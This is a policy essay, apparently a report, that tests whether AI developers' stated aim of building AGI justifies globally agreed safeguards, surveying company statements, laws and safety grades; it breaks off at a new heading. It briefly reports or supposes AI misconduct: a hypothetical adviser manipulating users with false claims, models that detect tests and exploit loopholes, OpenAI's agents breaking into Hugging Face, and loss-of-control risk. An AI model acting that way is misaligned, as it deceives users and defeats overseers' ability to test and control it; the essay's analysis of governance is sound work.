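# Whether developers' stated aim of building AGI justifies globally agreed safeguards on deployed AI systems

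## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, though people disagree about exactly what would count. Several of the companies that make today's most capable AI say publicly that they are trying to build AGI, and they also sell chatbots, writing tools and programming assistants to the general public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Some people conclude from this that states should agree on worldwide safeguards for those systems.

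Those 700 million people use general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This definition is easier to meet than that of AGI, because a program can draft letters, summarise contracts and write code without doing any of it as well as a competent person. General-purpose AI in this sense has been on sale for years.

### Five premises

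Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leading AI developers say that they aim to build AGI.
2. Their saying so gives others a reason to expect the attempt, and to hold the developers answerable for it.
3. The systems that these developers have already deployed influence people's decisions at scale.
4. The resulting risks cross borders, and no state or firm can contain them alone.
5. Safeguards on deployed systems would reduce those risks at acceptable cost.

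The conclusion is that states should agree on such safeguards globally.

Premise 1 is a claim about what companies have said, which anyone can check against the record. Premise 2 is about what follows from those statements, and the record can't settle that. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about users. Premises 4 and 5 each contain two claims, and refuting either one defeats the premise. For example, a risk might cross borders but still be one that a large state could contain alone, and a safeguard might work but cost too much.

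In this report, a model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a system is the model together with whatever surrounds it, such as the chat window, standing instructions, filters and tools it can use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes to new models as the field advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier without a threshold of size or computing power, and lets its boundary shift with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model. A deployed system is one that a developer has made available to users outside the company. A safeguard is any requirement meant to prevent or limit harm, including testing, disclosure, monitoring, bans on particular uses and duties to shut a system down. A global agreement is a commitment among states, binding or not,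 that is open to all states and includes those that host the leading developers.

### Two arguments in one

Suppose a firm runs mills on a river that flows through several countries, and has announced that it plans to build a dam. People downstream have a complaint about what the mills already put in the water and a worry about the dam, and each would stand without the other.

The five premises contain a similar pair of arguments. In the aim-based argument, the developers' attempt to build AGI justifies safeguards. This argument uses premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, and "risks" means the risks of the attempt. In the influence-based argument, the justification is that deployed systems already affect many people's decisions. This argument uses premises 3, 4 and 5, and "risks" means the risks of that influence. The two arguments are easy to confuse because "resulting risks" in premise 4 covers both kinds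 of risk.

The aim-based and influence-based arguments could each succeed without the other. Suppose a company has never spoken of AGI and wants only to sell a good adviser on shopping and health. Two hundred million people follow the adviser's recommendations, and tests show that it uses false claims to steer them towards sponsors' products. This is manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. The influence-based argument applies in full to this company, but the aim-based argument does not apply because premise 1 is false of the company.

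A company might declare AGI as its goal while its only product is a tool for checking chip designs, licensed to a few hundred engineering firms. The tool influences hardly anyone's decisions, so premise 3 is false of this company. But the tool's model is an early version of what the company hopes will become AGI, and a rule requiring independent testing before any model is released would give outsiders their first chance to examine it. If that testing makes the larger project safer, the aim-based argument succeeds without premise 3.

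The second case needs a step that the first does not: showing that a rule about the product also affects the project. Cleaner mills do not make a dam safer, although an inspector who visits the mills may learn a good deal about how the firm builds. The influence-based argument does not need this step, because the safeguards would govern the same systems that do the influencing. Premise 5 is therefore harder to establish for the aim-based argument, even though its wording is the same in both.

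So a successful attack on one argument may leave the conclusion standing. Showing that "AGI" is too vague to support an argument defeats premises 1 and 2, but the adviser with false claims still has two hundred million users. The two arguments can also support different safeguards. Concern about influence supports disclosure, tests for manipulation and monitoring of how people use a product. If the concern is the attempt to build AGI, the safeguards are more likely to be capability thresholds (measured levels of ability at which extra duties begin) and scrutiny of what a company does before it sells anything.

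Governments are now making a similar case. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, together with four civil-society signatories and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica (2026) reported. The signatories come close to asserting premise 4, since they hold that frontier models cross national borders "in their development, deployment and impact" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They also commit to safety standards across a model's whole life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation, which is broader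 than premise 5. Neither the United States nor China was among the six launch states, so the Call was not then a global agreement in the sense defined above.

Premises 1 and 2 play no part in the Call's preamble, so the signatories' reasons there would still hold if OpenAI renounced AGI. Their argument also differs somewhat from the influence-based one. Their first commitment focuses on the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. These risks depend on what a model can do, not on who made it, why they made it, or whether anyone takes its advice. This is some evidence that international safeguards can be justified without appealing to the stated aim, at least in the signatories' view, though the aim might still strengthen the case.

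### What "justify" can mean

Suppose all five premises are true. What they establish depends on which of three things "justify" means.

Developers' stated aim of building AGI might justify safeguards only in the sense that states are permitted to impose them. A government would then not wrong developers or users by doing so. Even this modest conclusion needs an argument, because safeguards place burdens on people that must be shown to be fair. A company that must give its model to outside testers before selling it loses time and perhaps secrets, and its customers wait longer for the product. But a permission would still leave every state free not to impose safeguards.

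A stronger reading is that the premises give states some reason to act, which other considerations may outweigh. If a firm announces that it will build a dam, the governments downstream have a reason to ask for the plans, but they might sensibly decide that asking is not worth a quarrel with the country where the firm has its headquarters.

On the strongest reading, the premises oblige states to act, so a state that refused would be doing wrong. The five premises seem too weak to support this reading. Premise 5 compares the safeguards only with their cost, not with the alternatives, and it is hard to see how a state could be obliged to adopt one remedy when a better one was available. It is also unclear exactly what the obligation would be. No state can bring about an agreement by itself, so the most one state could owe is to try, for example by negotiating in good faith and joining on fair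 terms if enough others do.

The state of the evidence affects which reading can be supported. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so early action can entrench measures that do not work, and delay can leave society exposed. Incomplete evidence may be enough to permit a precaution or to count in its favour, but it is less likely to show that everyone who declines the precaution is at fault.

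Even so, advocates tend to write in the strongest sense. The Paris signatories call it their "collective responsibility" to protect citizens and refer to the "absolute necessity" of rigorous evaluation standards. The word "should" in the argument's conclusion also suggests the strongest sense. A reader can reject that reading and still accept a weaker one. A stated aim might give real support to a weaker reading, for instance as a ground for asking a company questions, but very little to the strongest.

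### From training to release

Premise 5 concerns safeguards on deployed systems, but such a safeguard may take effect long before anyone outside the company uses one. One example is a duty, triggered by release, to test the system beforehand. Following a model from the start of its development helps show which safeguards can apply at each stage.

A developer first *trains* the model, which starts as a very large set of numbers called parameters. Computers adjust these little by little, using an enormous body of text, images and other data, until the model's outputs improve. Further rounds, known as post-training, refine it for particular tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A rule based only on the computing power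 used in the initial training would miss those gains. Governments could require a developer to give notice of a large training run, protect the parameters from theft, or stop if the model crosses a capability threshold.

The next stage is *testing*, in which the developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into doing harm. Governments can make such tests compulsory, give independent evaluators a right of access, or require publication of the results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The same review warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed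 until after release.

A developer may also use a model within the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such systems already do useful work, often with fewer restraints than the versions customers use. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. The paper cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders see almost none of this use because customers and journalists have no access to the systems.

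Safeguards at this stage therefore depend on requiring the company to disclose information. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires quarterly summaries of internal use and reports of incidents within 15 days, but Kwon and Casper point out that legislators left the key word "extensively" undefined and provided no independent way to check what companies report. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it can in most cases cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly include a company's use of its own system. Anyone who calls for rules on "deployed" AI without defining the term may be asking for more than the conclusion of the argument above, or may be understood as asking for less.

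A company can *release* a model to outside users through its own app or by letting other businesses connect their software to it. Either way, the model stays on computers that the company controls. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and out, record use and withdraw access. Governments can also require disclosure, monitoring and incident reporting, or ban particular uses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter to governments, gives the example of a ban on systems that lead users to believe they are dealing with a human being. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and Kwon and Casper read some of its provisions as also covering systems that a developer puts into service for its own use.

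Some safeguards matter only once a product is in use. At a United Nations summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She agreed that it should, and wanted the power to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. A company could honour such a condition for a model it runs on its own machines. It could not do so for an open-weight model, whose parameters it has published so that anyone can run or alter them, because copies it does not control may by then be on thousands of computers in dozens of countries.

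## What AI developers say they are trying to build

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says the company will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The Charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and the company still publishes it. OpenAI will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build AGI. If a careful and well-intentioned rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

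OpenAI has rewritten its mission statement several times. Its non-profit arm must describe its mission in a yearly US tax return, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether the organisation should keep its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 the goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to make a financial return. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans. In 2021 the mission became to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, and in 2022 OpenAI added the word "safely". The mission in the 2024 return contains no reference to safety or financial return, and is only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

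Willison remarks that the 2024 mission drops "safely", but for premise 1 it matters more that it drops "build". A company could fulfil that mission without building anything, provided it made sure that somebody else's AGI turned out well. So the sentence that OpenAI now repeats most often, and that the OpenAI Foundation also gives as its own mission, does not quite state an aim of building AGI. That aim appears in the Charter and in the company's plans.

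Those plans have also changed in tone. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), uses the term AGI only twice, whereas the much shorter Charter uses it twelve times. heise online took this as a turn away from AGI and towards questions of power. But Altman also wrote in *Our principles* that the goal was to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. The term AGI reappeared six weeks later in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which lists three current goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

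The automated researcher is the most specific of these goals. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that Altman used a livestream to describe plans for an assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a system that could handle entire research projects by itself by 2028. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki were more cautious, writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the intern stage, and it again gave March 2028 as the date for the full researcher. By "intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least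 once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

OpenAI has promised to build this system by a particular month, though it does not call the system AGI. The main user would be OpenAI itself, so the company could meet its target without releasing anything to the public.

### Other developers and other words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that he found the term imprecise and preferred "powerful AI". Anthropic used the same phrase around the Paris AI summit when it warned of "the autonomous risks of powerful AI systems". It is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a declared public purpose alongside profit. Its declared purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, which it could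 do while stopping well short of AGI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecasts AGI. He told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that if present progress continued for another year or two, perhaps less, it would produce what he calls a "country of geniuses" in data centres, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Although a company can forecast something without aiming for it, these systems would be Anthropic's product rather than a by-product of its business, so the company seems to be trying to build something like them.

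Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has long described AGI as its goal. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The paper defines AGI as a system that performs at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, summarises the plan in the winter 2025 edition of its safety index. The plan is not a promise to build AGI, but it suggests that people at the company intend to.

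Two other large US companies, Meta and Microsoft, prefer the term "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than the best people. In that sense, both are aiming beyond AGI. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described his vision of "personal superintelligence" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence".

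The usual meaning of "superintelligence" may not last. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that in September 2026 President Trump announced it as the US government's official term for AI, and that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used it before the Security Council the next day. Under that usage, the term includes customer-service chatbots, so a developer's stated aim of building superintelligence conveys almost nothing.

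The evidence for xAI and the leading Chinese developers comes largely from their leaders' public statements. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe and that it would try to build a good AGI to do so. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the primary objective of the company's AI work, and at a conference that September he described it as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

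### How firmly the statements bind

The aims that are hardest for a developer to drop are those in legal documents, such as Anthropic's corporate purpose and the mission in OpenAI's tax returns, because officials or courts may one day hold the organisation to them. Even these can change, as Willison's comparison shows.

Contracts are a rarer source of evidence about developers' aims. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has included terms about AGI, and the October 2025 version left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A court can enforce such a clause, but only between the two companies, and the clause permits Microsoft to pursue AGI without requiring it to.

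It is harder to say how binding OpenAI's Charter is. It contains the words "we commit", but no other party signed it, and a rival project would have little chance of enforcing its promise of assistance. Altman acknowledged in April that the company's operating principles may change and promised to be open about when and why they do. Published plans such as the June post are even easier to revise. Executives' remarks are the least binding, such as Altman's prediction in New Delhi, reported in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

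The more firmly a statement binds, the less it tends to specify. The legal documents contain goals so broad that almost any outcome could count as success, while the dates and descriptions of particular systems appear in blog posts, livestreams and speeches. Someone who wants to hold OpenAI to its March 2028 target would find nothing about it in the mission that the tax authority can examine. (Whether a company's words about its plans deserve belief at all is a separate matter.)

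### What the same companies say about the danger

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council at a meeting France convened. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Both asked governments to set safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026).

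Altman described two ways things could go very badly. AI might advance too fast for people to follow events or intervene, or its power might end up in too few hands. His warning about the second danger comes close to describing his own industry. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* quotes him as saying that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else".

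The two dangers Amodei described were misuse, for instance by terrorists seeking biological weapons, and loss of control over the models. He thought these were grave enough for the Council to consider, and not only ministries of the economy or technology. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying, "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," which is very nearly premise 4. He proposed that states begin with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reported that he also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common standards for testing, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Both men said their companies would slow down where safety required it.

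The companies have made similar statements outside their speeches to diplomats, which might be written for effect. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In its September post on automated research, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. It added that rapid progress of this kind was not necessarily something it ought to pursue, yet the same post contains the target of March 2028.

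Clément Delangue, the third chief executive at the meeting, disagreed with the emphasis. He runs Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he told the Council the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies and everyone else, and warned against deciding the technology's future on the basis of fear. He recommended open models as a remedy, and his company depends on them, so he has an interest in this view. Altman and Amodei may likewise have an interest in rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

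Like the risks named in the Paris Call, the dangers the three men described do not depend on anyone declaring AGI as a goal, so the speeches support premise 4 more directly than premise 1.

### Whether the companies have plans for control

If a company says it is building something that might escape human control, outsiders will want to know how it means to keep control. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on this under "existential safety". The reviewers gave two a D+, one a D, and six an F. Anthropic had the highest overall score across all six categories, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers found some "constructive attempts" at preventing existential catastrophe but judged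 the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", according to the AFP story in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

In the winter 2025 edition, the Institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that AGI stayed under control, although all three had published relevant research and had promised to pause if their models became too dangerous to handle safely. (Anthropic has since weakened that promise.) The Institute judged that Meta and xAI had only started to engage with the problem. It found no public DeepSeek or Alibaba policy on existential risk, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, replied that it was still working on a strategy. No company had published a numerical limit on how much risk of losing control it would accept.

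These grades are the opinions of seven outside reviewers, who relied mainly on public material and a questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A company that kept a good plan secret would score badly. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the Institute's criteria do not suit its way of developing models. The Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, so a reader might discount its harsher language. But the absence of a published strategy is easier to check than a grade, and OpenAI's own statement that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely also suggests that a strategy is missing.

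### How far premise 1 is true

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, has tried to count the projects working towards AGI. It found 45 projects in 30 countries in its 2017 survey, and 72 in 37 countries in its 2020 survey. Many were small or academic. Both surveys are out of date because they predate ChatGPT and the investment that followed it. The Future of Life Institute's list of nine companies can't update these counts because it is a selection of prominent developers.

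Premise 1 is only about the leading developers, so it does not require checking every developer. It is plainly true of OpenAI, which declared the aim of building AGI in its Charter and repeated it in a plan published in 2026. It also holds for Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though the best evidence for these companies is mostly statements by founders and chief executives, some of them two or three years old.

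Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are harder cases. If premise 1 requires a company to use the term AGI, it is doubtful for all three. If a company only has to describe AI that matches or exceeds capable people across most intellectual work, and say that it is working towards it, the premise holds for Meta and Microsoft. It also holds for Anthropic when Amodei's forecasts are read together with the company's purpose. The looser reading seems better, because under the stricter one a company could make the premise false by changing its vocabulary. However, the looser reading requires someone to interpret forecasts and slogans, and companies will contest the interpretation.

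Premise 1 seems to be false of Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and that talk of it was about creating God. A rule that applied only to developers who say they aim to build AGI would therefore exclude Mistral, which the Institute's reviewers ranked last for safety.

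## What a stated aim can show about a developer

A rule that applied only to developers who say they are building AGI would not cover Mistral. This is an objection to using a stated aim to decide who must obey the rule, but Premise 2 doesn't use it that way. It depends on whether developers' statements give outsiders evidence that they will try to build AGI, and whether those statements make them responsible for the attempt. Supporters of regulation sometimes add that a stated aim is an admission, so a company that has announced a dangerous project is in a poor position to complain when a government scrutinizes it.

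A statement can serve one of these four purposes well and another badly. For example, a burglar who tells people about a planned burglary gives the police useful evidence, but nobody would write a burglary law that applied only to people who announce their plans.

### Evidence of what will happen

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't committed to anything by it. Henderson, in *There's nothing wrong with signaling*, gives the example of tweeting about a political cause, which anyone can do however little they care about it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. For example, a friend who wants you to meet her at the station has no reason to lie about which train she is on. But *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a person can't credibly reveal what only she knows if others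 can see that she has a reason to misrepresent it.

AI companies have financial and recruiting reasons to say they are building AGI. The Los Angeles Times article *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that the leading private developers were heading for the stock market to raise the billions they need to build AGI, including money to pay researchers who can demand multimillion-dollar offers. Investors and researchers are likely to find a company more attractive if it says it is building AGI than if it says it is building a slightly better chatbot, whether or not it ever succeeds.

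A developer can also make promises about safety without committing itself to much. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI safety levels by the time it reached the third. The levels set stricter precautions for more capable models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise had disappeared from the company's policy. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version contained capability thresholds for level four, though the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised were missing. Whether or not this broke the promise, Anthropic faced few consequences for changing it.

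A *costly signal* is an action that would be too harmful to someone who was bluffing for them to take it. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* gives the example of economic sanctions, which also harm the economy of the government imposing them, so a government that cares little about the dispute won't impose them. The size of the cost matters less than how much it differs between sincere and insincere actors. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to how policymakers can assess one another's intentions on AI, a field where private companies lead much of the innovation and may not share their governments' motives.

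Anthropic's contracts for computing power look like a costly signal. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the filing required before Anthropic could sell shares to the public, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that most of the company's roughly $450 billion of cloud computing deals are noncancelable. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, for example, "regardless of actual usage".

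But a company might sign the same contracts without trying to build AGI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, and serving that many customers takes a great deal of computing power. So the contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expects enormous demand for AI, but weaker evidence of what it hopes to build. The business plan in the filing is more specific. On thezvi's reading, its core is "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

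Developers usually say that they aim to build AGI safely or responsibly, and this can also be checked against how they use their resources. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* noted that Anthropic's draft prospectus contained no figure for safety spending. The company had, however, said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. That figure is more informative than the word "safely", though it covers only one week, Anthropic reported it itself, and safety research may simply need less computing power than other research.

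### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how an outsider could combine what a firm says with what it spends.

Suppose an outsider thinks that a certain firm has a 20% chance of building AGI by some date. Firms that will succeed say in advance that they are building AGI with probability 0.9, and firms that won't succeed say so with probability 0.6. The firm makes the statement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

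(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

Out of 1,000 such firms, 180 of the 200 that will succeed make the statement, as do 480 of the 800 that will fail. An outsider who hears the statement knows that the firm is one of these 660, so its chance of success is about 27%. That is only seven percentage points above the 20% for all firms, because so many of the firms that will fail make the same statement.

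The outsider then learns that the firm is spending heavily on computing power, which is four times as likely in a firm that will succeed as in one that won't (say, 80% against 20%). That leaves 144 of the 180 firms that will succeed and 96 of the 480 that won't, so the probability that this firm will succeed is 144 out of 240, or 60%.

| What the outsider knows | Firms that fit | Of these, will succeed | Probability |
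|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the firm's words or spending | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| It says it is building AGI | 660 | 180 | 27% |
| It does not say so | 340 | 20 | 6% |
| It says so and spends heavily | 240 | 144 | 60% |

An outsider learns more here from a firm's silence than from the statement. Only 20 of the 340 silent firms will succeed, so an outsider who hears nothing from a firm should lower the estimated chance that it will succeed from 20% to about 6%.

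The step from 27% to 60% assumes that, among firms that will succeed, those that make the statement are no likelier to spend heavily than those that don't, and that the same holds among firms that won't succeed. This is doubtful, because a firm that talks about AGI may find it easier to raise money and then spend that money on chips. If, among firms that make the statement, those that will succeed were only twice as likely to spend heavily as those that won't, the final figure would be about 43% rather than 60%.

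The example is also about whether a developer will succeed, whereas premise 2 is only about whether it is trying. A statement is probably better evidence of trying than of future success, since a company that only pretended to be working on AGI would have to keep up the pretence in front of thousands of employees. But a government can't infer from either probability how dangerous the attempt would be, or whether a safeguard would help.

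### AGI as a marketing term

Some critics think that talk of AGI is mostly advertising. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, has called AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere", and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes this description with approval. On this view, companies use the term to make new products stand out from the rest of AI research, and it creates expectations that shape public debate far beyond what is technically feasible. Those expectations also attract money. *Deep Hype* points out that Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, announced in January 2023, had the pursuit of AGI among its objectives, and that investors who later valued OpenAI at $300 billion did so explicitly to fund AGI research.

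The public hears similar claims. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, cites OpenAI's suggestion that using one of its models is like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". It also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who keeps an online "AI Hype Wall of Shame".

If this objection is right, and the commercial motive is so strong that firms make the statement equally often whether or not they will succeed, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 in the worked example become equal. The statement then leaves the outsider's estimate at 20%. It gives no reason to lower the estimate, still less to conclude that AGI is impossible, because firms can also have a commercial motive to make claims that are true.

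Critics of AGI talk might also cite members of the UN's scientific panel on AI who warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric on 21 September 2026. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as though either everything will die or nothing much matters. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

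Their warning supports the marketing objection only a little. A reporter had asked about former employees of AI companies, such as Jacob Coxon, who had said that developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The panel members were therefore discussing warnings of extinction, by people who had left the companies, and not the companies' claims to be building AGI. Barral's own employer also has a stake in how frightened people are. What does carry over is Bengio's advice, because a company's announcement that it will build AGI is an extrapolation too, and outsiders should ask how much of it rests on anything they can check. (UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for "less hype, less fear" in February, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026).)

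In July, the UN panel found in a preliminary report that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, and that systems might eventually complete work that takes people days or weeks. Bengio said then that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increased, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. So a member of the panel could, without contradiction, dislike apocalyptic language and worry about catastrophe.

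Measured progress is better evidence than spending, and spending is better evidence than words. A good story can attract money, as *Deep Hype* suggests it has, but it doesn't help a model pass a test that outsiders designed and ran. However, outsiders don't run all the tests, and the panel also reported that existing safety tools often depend on limited data that the companies choose to disclose. People who regard AI as a normal technology, which will spread slowly like earlier ones, can accept the measurements and still expect the consequences to arrive over decades.

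This reply to the marketing objection weakens the aim-based argument. If outsiders should expect very capable AI from a company because of its spending and test results, they should expect it equally from a company that spends as much, scores as well and has never used the term AGI. Other evidence has then already justified the expectation, and the stated aim raises its probability by only a few percentage points.

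### Responsibility for what a developer foresees

People can be answerable for what they intend, for what they foresee, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. A firm that builds a dam intends to make a reservoir. If it foresees that the water will cover a farm, it owes the farmer compensation, even though it doesn't want to flood the farm. It owes him at least as much if it didn't foresee the flooding because it never checked which land the water would cover.

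A developer's announcement that it is building AGI shows what it intends. That intention doesn't include the harms that worry people, since no leading developer says it wants to lose control of its models or help someone make a weapon. Other statements show that developers foresee such harms. Mint's *25% Chance AI could be catastrophic, 75% chance it could thrive* reported that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this above 10% within the decade, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems act as people intend, according to The State of AI.

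Neither man concluded that his company should give up. Amodei thought a highly positive outcome was three times as likely as a catastrophic one, and people accept serious risks for large benefits in other settings. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a one-in-four chance of killing the patient, but the patient has consented and stands to benefit. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk, which seems to me a strong reason to expect precautions from anyone who takes it for them.

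A developer's stated aim of building AGI better supports holding it responsible when the developer has also said that AGI might be catastrophic. A developer that believes its work might end in catastrophe and goes ahead can't later claim to be surprised. But announcing the aim and the belief does little more than make the responsibility easier to prove. A rival with the same plans and fears would be just as responsible if it had told nobody, and a rival that had no fears because it never investigated the risks would be at fault for not investigating.

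This kind of responsibility most directly supports duties for the developer, such as paying for harm, insuring against it or taking precautions. A single state could impose all of these on companies within its borders, so the case for an agreement among states has to come from premise 4.

### Admissions and the complaint against regulation

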